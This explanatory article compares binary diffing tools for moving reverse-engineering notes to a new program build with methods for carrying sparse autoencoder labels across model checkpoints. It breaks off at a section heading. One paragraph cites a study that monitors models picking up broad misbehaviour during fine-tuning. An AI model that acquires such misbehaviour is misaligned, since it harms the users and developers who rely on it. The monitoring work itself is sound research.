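# Carrying annotations to a new program build and to a new neural network checkpoint

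## What a name or comment is attached to

Reverse engineers work out how a compiled program operates without its source code. They do this to find security holes, analyze malware, or keep unsupported equipment working. As they work, they name functions and add comments beside instructions. When the vendor releases a new version, those notes are still attached to the old one.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, has more recently run into a similar problem. Researchers identify internal units that respond to one recognisable thing, such as legal text, and give each a short label. When someone trains the network further or produces a new set of units, it is not immediately clear where each old label belongs.

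In both fields, carrying annotations over starts with finding the counterpart of each annotated item. How hard that is depends on what the annotation is attached to. In a program it is attached to an address, while in a network it is attached to a position in a numbered list, which is a weaker attachment.

### Compiled programs and their addresses

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and each compiled version of a program is a build. The compiler can keep the names of functions and global variables in the file, in a symbol table that lists their addresses. It can also include debugging information that links machine code to source lines and variable names. The program runs without either, so vendors often remove them, leaving a stripped binary. *SK2Decompile* (2025), a paper on turning machine code back into readable source, shows the same code before and after stripping.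 In the stripped version, placeholders such as `sub_FFB80` replace function names such as `deadlock_search` and `change_victim`. The tool that displays the code creates these placeholders from the functions' addresses, written in base 16.

That tool is a disassembler. It converts bytes back into instructions and then tries to rebuild the structure lost in compilation. It has to find the functions first, which *XDA* (2020) defines as recovering each one's start and end addresses. This is hard because functions are constructs of the source language, and machine code has only jumps and calls. Popular compilers leave some helpful metadata even in stripped files, which is why modern tools can handle most executables, according to *B-Side* (2024).

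The disassembler draws a flow graph of each function, with blocks of instructions as nodes and the jumps between them as edges. It also draws a call graph of the program, with an edge from each function to the functions it calls. Either graph can lack edges, since a program may compute the destination of a jump or call only while it runs.

Readable text strings stay in the file, and so do the names of functions that the program imports from outside libraries. *Neural Reverse Engineering of Stripped Binaries using Augmented Control Flow Graphs* (2019) treats these imported names as the most informative evidence of what a piece of code does. For example, a function that calls `connect` and `setsockopt` is evidently opening a network connection. *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (2026), a dataset that covers many builds of the same programs, rates imported names as highly useful and the call graph as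 moderately useful. It rates the variable names that tools reconstruct as poor evidence because they vary with the compiler.

Markup is everything an analyst adds to a disassembled program. In Ghidra, a free reverse-engineering suite from the US National Security Agency, it covers function names and signatures, labels, data types and five kinds of comment, according to Ghidra's *Version Tracking Markup Items Table*. Ghidra attaches all of it to addresses. For example, the command that writes a comment, documented in Ghidra's *Interface Listing*, takes an address, a comment type and the text. IDA, the main commercial disassembler, works similarly. Each address can have a numbered record, which Hex-Rays' *nalt.hpp File Reference* calls a netnode, and IDA stores names and comments there.

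This works very well within one build. An address identifies one location, and two analysts with different tools find the same bytes there. If they loaded the program at different base addresses, all their addresses differ by the same constant. IDA handles such a shift by changing the mapping from addresses to records, as Hex-Rays' *ida_netnode* explains, so each note stays with its location.

An invented program has three functions in a row. For the second build, the developers add code to the first function, which grows from 128 bytes to 224, and leave the other two unchanged.

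| Function in the source | Start in build 1 | Start in build 2 | Old note at that address |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open_log` | 0x401000 | 0x401000 | "open_log" |
| `check_licence` | 0x401080 | 0x4010E0 | "send_report" |
| `send_report` | 0x4010E0 | 0x401140 | none |

An analyst who copied the notes by address would place the first one correctly. The note for `check_licence` would land in the middle of `open_log`, and `check_licence` itself would be named "send_report", which is worse than having no name. Adding the same offset to every address would not fix this, because one function has not moved and the other two have.

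Real updates are much larger. In *Version Tracking in Ghidra*, Ford compared two versions of a 3D printer's firmware. The older had 2,927 functions and the newer had 4,869, and every function in the newer one had a default name, FUN_ followed by its address. These names change with the addresses from build to build, so they don't help with matching.

The source function persists between builds. Somebody wrote `check_licence` once, and the compiler translated it twice. Whether two compiled functions are the same therefore usually has a true answer, even where only the vendor could confirm it, and matching algorithms look for evidence of that answer in the bytes and graphs. The answer is less clear when a compiler folds a small function into its caller, or when developers reorganise a program so thoroughly that, as Ghidra's *Version Tracking Introduction* notes, none of the candidate pairings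 is quite right.

### Activations, latents and labels

A language model passes text through a series of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer produces a list of numbers called the activation. One position in that list is, loosely, a neuron. The weights, which training adjusts, determine each layer's output. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment of training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specific body of text.

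Fine-tuning normally doesn't change a network's layout, so neuron 512 of layer 15 still exists afterwards. Neurons would be convenient places to attach labels if each had a single clear meaning, but many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap a little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with five directions in a two-dimensional plane. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

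A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover such directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic. An encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into $m$ numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

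ReLU replaces negative values by zero. Each $i$ is one latent. The vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the threshold $b_i$ decide when and how strongly the latent is active, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\Big]$$

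The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes latent activity so that only a few latents are active on any one token. Other designs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ most active latents. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, the largest with about 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

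Templeton and colleagues call these units "features". The word "latent" is more careful because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, researchers are trying to establish whether the units correspond to the model's own features.

A label is a short text filed under a latent's number. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, files each label under a model, dictionary and index, and the dictionary's name includes the layer, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. For example, Neuronpedia describes latent 2617 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, as "references to API endpoints and documentation". A language model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote that description. The usual procedure is to show such a model the passages on which the latent is most active and ask what they have in common. Visitors can also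 add their own explanations and vote on them.

### What the number of a latent guarantees

Within one dictionary, the number 2617 always identifies the same encoder row, threshold and direction, but it has no meaning outside that dictionary because the order of the latents is arbitrary and depends on the training run. A dictionary with three latents, for activations with only two numbers, shows why. In this example, the thresholds and $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$ are zero, the labels are invented, and the activation is $\mathbf{x} = (2.6,\ 0.8)$.

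| Number | Number after reordering | Label | Encoder row $\mathbf{w}_i$ | Direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ | Latent activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | French text | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | Python code | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | legal citations | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

In the original order, the reconstruction is 2·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). In the new order, it is 1·(0.6, 0.8) + 2·(1, 0) + 0·(0, 1), which is the same sum. But a researcher who carried labels over by latent number would now find the label "French text" on the latent for legal citations.

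The general argument takes two lines. Stack the encoder rows into a matrix $W$, make the directions the columns of $D$, and let $\Pi$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders a list when it multiplies it. Replace $W$ by $\Pi W$, the thresholds $\mathbf{b}$ by $\Pi\mathbf{b}$, and $D$ by $D\Pi^\top$. ReLU treats every entry separately, so the latent activations become $\Pi\mathbf{f}$, and

$$D\Pi^\top\,\Pi\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \quad\text{because}\quad \Pi^\top\Pi = I.$$

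Reordering the latents only changes the order in which the penalty adds up its terms. Both parts of the standard training objective therefore stay the same for every possible activation, so the objective doesn't favor any order. For 16,384 latents, the number of equally good orders has nearly 62,000 digits. To break the tie, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) builds a preferred order into training.

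A latent's scale is also arbitrary unless some convention fixes the lengths of the directions, because doubling a direction's length and halving the latent's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Templeton and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the product $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, which the rescaling doesn't change. A note such as "only trust this latent above 5" is of little use to a reader who doesn't know the convention.

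Neuronpedia has entries in other dictionaries that look similar to latent 2617. In a dictionary for layer 9 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a larger model in the same family, it describes latent 31029 as "references to API-related components". In one for layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it describes latent 3235 as "key elements related to API documentation and metadata". The latent numbers are unrelated across dictionaries. The similar wording is at best a hint that the latents are related, since all three descriptions are summaries by gpt-4o-mini.

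A latent's number can change when the network does, just as an address can change when the program does. But an address belongs to the build, so it stays the same when an analyst switches from IDA to Ghidra. A latent's number belongs to the dictionary, which is one of the analyst's tools, so if two teams study the same network with their own dictionaries, their numbers won't correspond.

It is also less clear what persists, though it may be the feature of the model that the latent captures, if there is one. A latent can have a number without capturing any feature. In Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so there was nothing to label for most of its numbers. Zhao adds that no amount of training on reconstruction can reliably tell apart two features that always occur together in the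 data. He concludes that a dictionary is a proposed coordinate system that needs testing, and should not be treated as the one true list of features.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a sparse autoencoder nearly identifiable if independent trainings, given unlimited data, must yield approximately the same directions and latent activations, up to order and sign. If that held in practice, every label would have a counterpart in the other dictionary, and carrying labels over would only require finding the right permutation. Separate training runs on one model can fall short of this. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* reports a theoretical guarantee of uniqueness up to order and scale, but it assumes zero reconstruction error, and a dictionary that explains 65% of the variance is far from meeting that assumption.

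### Three kinds of change

A new build of a program is one kind of change, but on the network side either the model or the dictionary can change, and it matters a good deal which one did.

**The model changes and the dictionary stays.** A researcher trains a dictionary on one checkpoint and applies it, frozen, to another. The numbers survive by construction, because the list of directions is the same list. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a baseline of this type, in a study of models that pick up broad misbehaviour while developers fine-tune them. The baseline uses a small dictionary of 256 latents, trained only on the original model. At every checkpoint $k$ the researchers average the model's activations over 115 neutral prompts, encode the average into a vector $\mathbf{z}^{(k)}$, and compute the drift

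$$\Delta\mathbf{z}^{(k)} = \big(\mathbf{z}^{(k)} - \mathbf{z}^{(0)}\big)\,/\,\|\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(0)}\|,$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(0)}$ is the average activation before fine-tuning. Subtracting latent by latent makes sense only because entry 17 is the same direction in both vectors. Whether the model still uses that direction for the same purpose is a separate question, and the arithmetic cannot settle it.

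A frozen dictionary can also fit other checkpoints poorly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M, a small open model, through training. This matrix is the model's last set of weights and turns activations into scores for the next token. A dictionary trained on the final checkpoint's matrix reconstructs it well but fails on the matrices from early checkpoints.

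**The dictionary changes and the model stays the same.** Someone retrains the dictionary with a different random seed or size. Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, all describe the same layer of the same model. In the largest, the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is number 31,164,353, which does not exist in the other two. The model still represents the bridge, but a smaller dictionary may represent it with a broader latent or may have missed it.

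**Both change.** The model and the dictionary both change when a team trains a new dictionary for every release of its model. *Learning to Read Out* trains 32 independent dictionaries, one for each of 32 checkpoints. Each reconstructs its own checkpoint, though with many more latents active at once, and the dictionaries share no common numbering. (A single dictionary trained on all the checkpoints does have one, but it needs extra weights for each checkpoint.) When an old label has no counterpart in the new dictionary, the model may have lost the feature or the new dictionary may have failed to pick it up, and comparing the two dictionaries alone can't show which. Training a second dictionary on the old model would help, because any label missing from that one was lost without any change to the model.

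## Matching the functions of two builds

Matching functions between builds is an established practice, usually called binary diffing. The tools describe each function by properties that tend to survive recompilation and pair functions whose properties agree. They then use the call graph to match functions with too little content to identify on their own.

Most later work builds on or competes with the tool BinDiff. Bourquin, King and Robbins report in *BinSlayer* that Thomas Dullien and his colleagues developed BinDiff's algorithm between 2002 and 2005. Zynamics, now part of Google, sold the tool as an add-on for IDA, and version 8 is open source.

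### BinDiff's procedure

An attribute is a value that BinDiff computes from a function, such as a hash of its bytes. zynamics' *BinDiff Manual* lists the attributes roughly in order of reliability and explains how the tool uses them:

1. BinDiff computes the most reliable attribute for every function in both builds.
2. If a value occurs exactly once in each build, BinDiff pairs the two functions.
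3. If a value occurs several times in both builds, BinDiff takes only the functions that share it and tries the next attribute on them. This "drill down" continues until it finds unique pairs, runs out of attributes, or reaches an attribute on which none of the functions agree.
4. If a value has no match in the other build, the function stays unmatched for now.
5. For each new pair, BinDiff gathers the callers of both functions, and then their callees, and drills down within those small sets.
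6. It matches the blocks inside the newly paired functions, and then the functions that matched blocks call.
7. It starts again with the next attribute on whatever is left.

Spreading along the call graph works well because an attribute value that is common in the whole program is often unique among the few functions a given caller uses. Bourquin and colleagues show this by running a simple version of the algorithm on a program of 19 functions and an identical copy. They compare functions only by a triple: the number of blocks, the number of edges between them and the number of calls. Nine functions have a unique triple and match immediately. Spreading matches five more, then another two.

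Three functions stay unmatched even though the two programs are the same. Rerunning the matching on only the unmatched functions would match one of them, because its triple is then unique. The other two each have one block, one edge and no calls, and neither the triple nor the call graph distinguishes them.

### What the attributes measure

The main attributes appear below in the manual's order, with zynamics' own grades for match quality.

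| Attribute | What has to agree | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Byte hash | every byte of the function | very good |
| Name | a real name, not a placeholder | very good |
| Flow-graph MD index of caller and callee | the shapes of two functions joined by a call | very good |
| Flow-graph MD index | the shape of the function | good |
| Prime product | how often each instruction occurs | good |
| Call-graph MD index | the function's position in the call graph | good |
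| Address order | position among otherwise equivalent functions | poor |
| String references | all the strings that the function uses | medium |
| Loop count | the number of loops | poor |
| Call order | the place of the call inside a matched caller | very poor |

The grades largely follow how unlikely it is that two unrelated functions would share a value. Two long functions with identical bytes are almost certainly the same function, whereas thousands of unrelated functions contain exactly one loop. The order matters because BinDiff looks for further pairs among the callers and callees of each pair it matches, so one wrong pair can lead to others.

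Reliable attributes often don't apply, though. Gao, Reiter and Song (2008), in *BinHunt*, compared two builds of the compression program gzip whose source code differed by five lines in one function. None of the 75 non-empty functions were identical in the two builds, mainly because the compiler had ordered their blocks differently, so a byte hash would have found no matches.

Matching names are excellent evidence that two functions correspond, and one of the few ways to match imported functions, which have no code in the file. However, a stripped build has few names. Bourquin and colleagues also warn that very different functions can share a name, such as `main`, and Gao and colleagues ignored names because malware authors can change them at will.

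The MD index summarizes the shape of a graph as a number. It depends on each node's level, counted from either the entry or the exits, so reordering blocks in the file doesn't change it. BinDiff computes it for the flow graph inside a function and for the call graph around it. Matching calls, which requires both the caller's and the callee's indexes to agree, is stricter than matching single functions. It is also slower, because the number of calls usually grows faster than the number of functions as programs get larger.

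To compute the prime product, BinDiff assigns a small prime to each instruction name and multiplies the primes for all the instructions in a function. Suppose `mov` is 2, `add` is 3 and `cmp` is 5. A function containing `mov`, `add`, `mov` has the product 12 in any order, and adding a `cmp` makes it 60. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so two functions with equal products contain each instruction the same number of times. The product ignores operands, so functions that differ only in whether they add 1 or 100 have the same product.

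String references help most with error-handling code, which tends to have little structure but many messages. BinDiff combines all the strings a function uses into one hash, so rewording a single message breaks the match.

The weakest attributes are useful only within a small group. BinDiff uses address order only for functions that already agree on two versions of the MD index, and only if the group has the same size in both builds. It uses call order only when it has already matched the caller. If the old caller calls two indistinguishable functions one after the other, the new caller probably calls them in the same order, but this guess is reasonable only if the callers really correspond.

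### Six functions

An invented program for a radio has six functions. `check_read` and `check_write` are placeholders that the developers never filled in, and both return 1. In the new build, the developers extended `report_fault`, deleted `export_v1` and added `sync_clock`. The hashes are shortened to two characters.

| Function in build 1 | Hash in build 1 | Strings | Calls | Hash of its counterpart in build 2 |
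|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_frame` | 3F | none | `check_read` | 3F |
| `write_frame` | A1 | none | `check_write` | A1 |
| `check_read` | 07 | none | none | 07 |
| `check_write` | 07 | none | none | 07 |
| `report_fault` | C4 | "bad checksum" | none | D8 |
| `export_v1` | 9E | "old format" | none | no counterpart |

The matching tool receives the code of the new build but none of these names. To keep the run short, it uses three attributes in this order: byte hash, prime product, string references.

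The hashes 3F and A1 occur once in each build, so the tool pairs `read_frame` and `write_frame` with their counterparts. Each of them moved together with the function it calls, so the distance stored in the call instruction stayed the same. The hash 07 occurs twice in each build, and drilling down doesn't distinguish the two placeholders because they have the same instructions and no strings.

The tool then looks at the callees of the new pairs. `read_frame` calls one function in each build, and the tool pairs those two. It does the same for `write_frame`. The placeholders had nothing distinctive in them, so the tool matched them by their callers.

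`report_fault` and `export_v1` are left. The prime product gives no match for `report_fault`, because the extra code changed it. The function's string still occurs in only one function of each build, so the last attribute pairs those two. `export_v1` matches nothing on any attribute and correctly stays unmatched, as does `sync_clock` in the new build.

If one function had called both placeholders, the tool could have distinguished them only by the order of the calls. Wrongly pairing `read_frame` with `write_frame` would have led the tool to mismatch the placeholders too.

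### Ghidra's correlators

Ghidra splits this work among separate correlators. The analyst chooses which to run and which of the proposed pairs to accept.

According to Ghidra's *Version Tracking Program Correlators*, the strictest correlators look for one-to-one matches. One compares the bytes of functions. Another masks the operands first, so that a different choice of registers doesn't prevent a match, and a third compares only instruction names. A data correlator can find strings and tables that occur once in each program, even where nobody has marked data in the new program, but the function correlators consider only functions already defined there.

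Duplicate correlators report the matches that exact correlators skip because a value occurs more than once in at least one program. They often find boilerplate functions and switch tables. For the two placeholders in the radio program, they would report four candidate pairs, two of them wrong. Symbol-name correlators compare names after removing any address that Ghidra appended, and they ignore most default names, such as those that begin with `FUN_`.

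The reference correlators spread matches, but they do it differently from BinDiff. They start from pairs that the analyst has accepted, which can be functions, data or both, and then look at every function that refers to them:

1. Ghidra gives each accepted pair a weight, based on the logarithm of the probability that any one function refers to it.
2. It builds a feature vector for each referring function in both programs. The vector contains the weights of the accepted pairs to which the function refers.
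3. For each reference to something still unmatched, it adds an entry that no other function has, with the probability set at 0.5.
4. It scores each old function against each new one by the angle between their vectors, and keeps the highest-scoring pairs.
5. It removes results that have no clear winner.

Suppose the weight is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. An encryption table that 5 in 1,000 functions use then weighs 5.30, a logging routine that 200 in 1,000 functions call weighs 1.61, and each unmatched reference weighs 0.69. An old function uses the table, the logging routine and one unmatched item. A candidate in the new build that does the same gets a cosine of

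$$\frac{5.30^2 + 1.61^2}{5.30^2 + 1.61^2 + 0.69^2} \approx 0.98.$$

A candidate that references only the logging routine and one unmatched item scores about 0.27. Sharing a rare reference counts for far more than sharing one that appears in half the program. Unmatched entries never count as shared, so they lower the score until the analyst accepts more pairs.

In an example from Ghidra's documentation, the function `__onexit` doesn't appear among the results at the default threshold. It appears at a lower threshold, and its score is low because it refers to functions that have no accepted match yet. A reference correlator is therefore worth running again after each batch of accepted pairs.

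### BSim and Diaphora

Most of the attributes so far depend on the instructions the compiler chose or the shape it gave the code. BSim, added in Ghidra 11.0, compares functions after decompilation. Ghidra translates each function into p-code, its simplified instruction language, and normalizes it. BSim extracts features from the control and data flow of the normalized p-code and compares the resulting vectors. It then uses the call graph to raise the scores of pairs whose neighbours also match and to choose between conflicting pairs.

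clearbluejar's *ghidriff BSIM* describes adding BSim to ghidriff, a tool that compares programs with Ghidra. It concludes that BSim is a net gain, though it slows the comparison a little and some of ghidriff's own correlators already did similar structural matching, somewhat less well. These are first impressions without measurements.

Diaphora is an open-source plugin for IDA that Koret has maintained since 2015 (*Diaphora*). It exports IDA's analysis of each program to a database file, then runs a series of heuristics over two such files. Some heuristics, such as checking for equal hashes or equal flow graphs, resemble BinDiff's attributes. Diaphora can also compare the pseudo-code, the C-like text that a decompiler produces, and users can add their own heuristics. Several heuristics apply only to functions that are "big enough", because two tiny functions can easily match by accident.

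Diaphora sorts its results into best matches (no relevant change found), partial matches and unmatched functions. Koret tried it on `sqldiff`, a utility that contains the SQLite database engine, using his own build of SQLite as the annotated program. Diaphora matched 237 functions as unchanged and nearly 1,000 partially. Because he had compiled SQLite separately, most of the useful matches were between similar but not identical functions.

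### Undoing a wrong match

BinDiff matches functions greedily, accepting the best available pair and using it to find more. Gao and colleagues object that a wrong pair then leads to other wrong pairs. Mengin and Rossi (2021), in *Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem via Belief Propagation*, add that a tool that looks for new pairs among the neighbours of functions already matched can miss a better match elsewhere in the program.

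Bourquin and colleagues run BinDiff's greedy algorithm first, then apply the Hungarian method to the functions it left unmatched. This method finds the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total cost, and researchers also use it to pair the latents of two dictionaries. The cost of a pair is the sum of the differences between the two functions' numbers of blocks, edges and calls. For example, turning a function with 7 blocks, 9 edges and 1 call into one with 8 blocks, 10 edges and 1 call costs 2, while deleting it costs 17.

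They tested this on eight Unix utilities, comparing older versions with a newer one. The combination found more correct pairs than the greedy algorithm alone, especially between distant versions. It also produced wrong ones, because the best overall assignment can include pairs that have little in common. It never changes a pair that the greedy part has made.

BinHunt can undo an earlier match. It searches for the largest set of function pairs in which one function calls another in the old build if and only if their partners do so in the new one. The search starts with the function that has the strongest candidate and tries each possible partner. For each choice, it removes the remaining pairs that would contradict it and continues with the rest. It then tries leaving the function out. To save time, it abandons any line of search that could not beat the best result so far even if all the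 remaining functions matched perfectly.

BinHunt compares functions by running the same kind of search on their flow graphs. It expresses each block's outputs as formulas in its inputs, and a theorem prover checks whether two blocks' formulas are equivalent. Equivalent blocks score 1.0 if they use the same registers and 0.9 if they don't.

Despite the changes throughout gzip, BinHunt paired all 75 non-empty functions correctly in about an hour on a desktop computer of the time. It needed only half an hour to correctly pair all 470 non-empty functions of the archiving program tar, many of which were identical in both builds. In a component of Microsoft's ASP.NET, it matched all 38 old functions, and the one new function left unmatched, `FlipSlashes`, was the security fix.

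In all three cases the builds differed only by a security patch, which makes them about as easy to compare as two builds can be. BinHunt requires calls to agree exactly, which would be a handicap in an ordinary update. If a developer makes one existing function call another, BinHunt cannot keep both in its set of matches. Bourquin and colleagues also consider it too slow for larger programs.

### QBinDiff's objective

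QBinDiff, which Mengin developed with Rossi, gives credit for calls that agree without insisting that all of them do. Write $s_{ii'}$ for the similarity, between 0 and 1, of function $i$ in the old build and function $i'$ in the new one. Set $x_{ii'}$ to 1 if the two are paired and to 0 otherwise. With the settings that Mengin and Rossi use, QBinDiff looks for the pairing that maximizes

$$\alpha \sum_{i,\,i'} s_{ii'}\,x_{ii'} \;+\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{(i,j)\in E_A}\;\sum_{(i',j')\in E_B} x_{ii'}\,x_{jj'},$$

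where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of calls in the two builds, and each function has at most one partner. The first sum rewards pairs with similar content. The second counts preserved calls, cases in which $i$ calls $j$ and the partner of $i$ calls the partner of $j$. At $\alpha = 1$ the calls don't matter and the Hungarian method solves the problem exactly. At $\alpha = 0$ only the calls matter. The default is 0.75.

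Mengin and Rossi derive this from the cost of editing one call graph into the other. If each deletion or insertion costs $d$, deleting one function and inserting another costs $2d$. Changing one into the other costs $1 - s_{ii'}$, so pairing them saves $s_{ii'} + 2d - 1$. The same reasoning applies to calls, so the pairing with the largest total savings gives the lowest-cost edit. They set $d = \tfrac12$, which makes the saving for a pair of functions $s_{ii'}$.

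In the radio program, suppose the four functions with unchanged bytes have similarity 1 with their counterparts, `report_fault` has 0.8, and `export_v1` has 0.3 with the unrelated `sync_clock`. Matching the correct pairs, along with `export_v1` and `sync_clock`, preserves both calls and scores 0.75 × 5.1 + 0.25 × 2 = 4.325. Swapping the placeholders loses both calls and lowers the score to 3.825. The objective therefore favors the correct placeholder pairs without any rule about which functions to match first.

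The best-scoring solution also includes a false pair, `export_v1` and `sync_clock`, because leaving it out would lower the score to 4.1. With $d = \tfrac12$ a pair never has a negative value, and QBinDiff finds a partner for every function of the smaller program. Mengin (2021) suggests lowering $d$ in *Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem*, the thesis behind the tool. This subtracts a constant from every similarity. If the constant were 0.4, the false pair would have a value of −0.075 and would be left out. Mengin did not test this, leaving it for later work.

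No known method solves the problem exactly in reasonable time for large programs. QBinDiff approximates the answer by belief propagation, in which the candidate pairs repeatedly exchange numbers. After each round, every pair has a score

$$b_{ii'} = w_{ii'} - \max\Big(0,\ \max_{k'\neq i'} f_{ik'}\Big) - \max\Big(0,\ \max_{k\neq i} g_{ki'}\Big) + c_{ii'}.$$

Here $w_{ii'}$ is the pair's own value, and $f_{ik'}$ and $g_{ki'}$ are the current strengths of rival partners for $i$ and $i'$. The term $c_{ii'}$ adds support from other pairs whose calls would line up with this one, and it grows with the evidence for those pairs. The full version has another small term that helps the values converge. A pair with a positive score is in the current solution but can leave in a later round if a rival becomes stronger. After at most 1,000 rounds, a final one-to-one assignment resolves any conflicts.

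QBinDiff scales poorly to large programs. Two programs with 3,473 functions each have about 12 million candidate pairs, and in principle QBinDiff has to consider every combination of two pairs. For programs this large, Mengin and Rossi first discard the 90% of candidates that look least likely, which can remove correct matches.

### How QBinDiff compares with other tools

Mengin tested 18 versions of Zlib, 33 of Libsodium and 17 of OpenSSL, all open-source libraries written in C. He compiled them with the same compiler and settings, stripped them, and compared every version with every other version of the same library, for a total of 817 comparisons. The programs have an average of 153 functions for Zlib, 589 for Libsodium and 3,473 for OpenSSL.

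The correct matches between neighbouring versions came from reading source code, change logs and function names. Chaining these matches gave the correct ones for more distant versions. On average, 96% of functions in Zlib have a counterpart, 79% in Libsodium and 72% in OpenSSL.

Precision is the share of proposed pairs that are correct, and recall is the share of true pairs that the tool found. The thesis swaps the two formulas, but the figures fit these definitions. The table gives precision first, then recall.

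| Method | Zlib | Libsodium | OpenSSL | Matching time, OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QBinDiff | 0.955 / 0.995 | 0.722 / 0.880 | 0.605 / 0.783 | 213 s |
| Hungarian method, content only | 0.953 / 0.992 | 0.699 / 0.847 | 0.522 / 0.670 | 26 s |
| Greedy spreading, then Hungarian | 0.946 / 0.985 | 0.704 / 0.854 | 0.522 / 0.670 | 24 s |
| BinDiff | 0.943 / 0.975 | 0.752 / 0.869 | 0.572 / 0.681 | 3 s |
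| Diaphora | 0.978 / 0.940 | 0.783 / 0.831 | 0.577 / 0.565 | 61 s |

QBinDiff has the highest recall on all three libraries, by a wide margin on OpenSSL. BinDiff and Diaphora are more precise on Libsodium, partly because they can leave a function unmatched. Mengin and Rossi argue that recall generally matters more than precision in binary diffing. This is less obvious when carrying notes to a new build, since a wrong name can mislead an analyst more than a missing one.

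The results also depend on the distance between versions, which the averages don't show. All the methods come close to the correct answer for neighbouring versions. Recall falls as versions grow further apart, and it falls faster for the local methods. QBinDiff therefore offers little to an analyst who updates notes at every release, but it may help a lot after ten skipped releases.

Mengin also asked whether the similarity measure or the matching strategy matters more. QBinDiff's own simple measure counts features such as instructions by type, blocks, jumps, callers and callees. He replaced it with three learned measures, Gemini, GraphMatching and DeepBinDiff, and combined each with different matching strategies. On OpenSSL, moving from the Hungarian method to QBinDiff's alignment raised recall from 0.670 to 0.783 with the simple measure, from 0.467 to 0.685 with Gemini, and from 0.408 to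 0.686 with GraphMatching. DeepBinDiff was too slow to run on OpenSSL.

The learned measures never beat the simple one under the same strategy, even though Mengin had trained Gemini and GraphMatching on functions from these same libraries. He found that they recognise near-identical functions very well but give low scores to functions that have changed more. Their training labels marked any two functions with different names as completely different, however similar the functions were.

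He concludes that the matching strategy has more influence than the similarity measure. Alignment helped with every measure on every library, but whether the strategy matters more than the measure depends on which combinations are compared. When the starting point was a learned measure with the Hungarian method, switching to the simple measure raised recall at least as much as switching to alignment in five of six cases on Zlib and Libsodium. On OpenSSL, the two changes had about the same effect.

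The greedy row in the table is also somewhat suspect. It comes from Mengin's adaptation of another tool's algorithm, and its results on OpenSSL are identical to the Hungarian method's to three decimals. Spreading seems to have contributed almost nothing there, so BinDiff's own row is a better guide to what greedy matching can do.

All the programs came from one compiler at one optimization level, and Mengin, who built the tool, also decided which matches were correct. In Libsodium, the developers had split several functions into a short one that other code calls and a longer one that does the work. Mengin had relied largely on names, so his answer key pairs the old function with the short one. QBinDiff sometimes found a pairing that scored better than the key on both content and calls. Neither pairing can be fully right, because every tool in the comparison allows a function only one partner.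 An analyst who had commented the old function line by line would want most of those comments in the longer one.

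## Transferring the markup and checking it

A matching tool proposes pairs, and the analyst then has to decide which to trust, copy the names and comments across, and find the mistakes. Ghidra splits this work into small steps that the analyst approves, whereas BinDiff can import all its matches in one command.

### Preparing the two programs

Matching tools compare what the disassembler recovered, so disassembly errors can cause matching errors. Ghidra's version-tracking wizard first checks how well Ghidra has analyzed each program and how well the two analyses agree. According to Ghidra's *Version Tracking Workflow*, analysts who ignore these warnings can expect both missing and incorrect matches. Matching works best if they clean up both programs in the same way and end up with similar numbers of functions.

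For firmware, this preparation can be most of the work. Gardiner (2026), in *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff*, compared the software of three variants of a truck's brake controller before and after an update, six files in all. The S12X processor reaches most of its memory through movable windows, and IDA's automatic analysis at first found none of the main application code.

Gardiner wrote scripts that prepared all six files in the same way and resolved calls that IDA could not follow. Many of the remaining disassembly errors came from mistaking a range of working memory addresses for program code. After these repairs, the functions IDA had found covered 60% to 80% of the changed bytes in the main application area. BinDiff cannot match a function that the disassembler has not found, so it could not have transferred any notes on code outside these functions.

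### Accepting and applying in Ghidra

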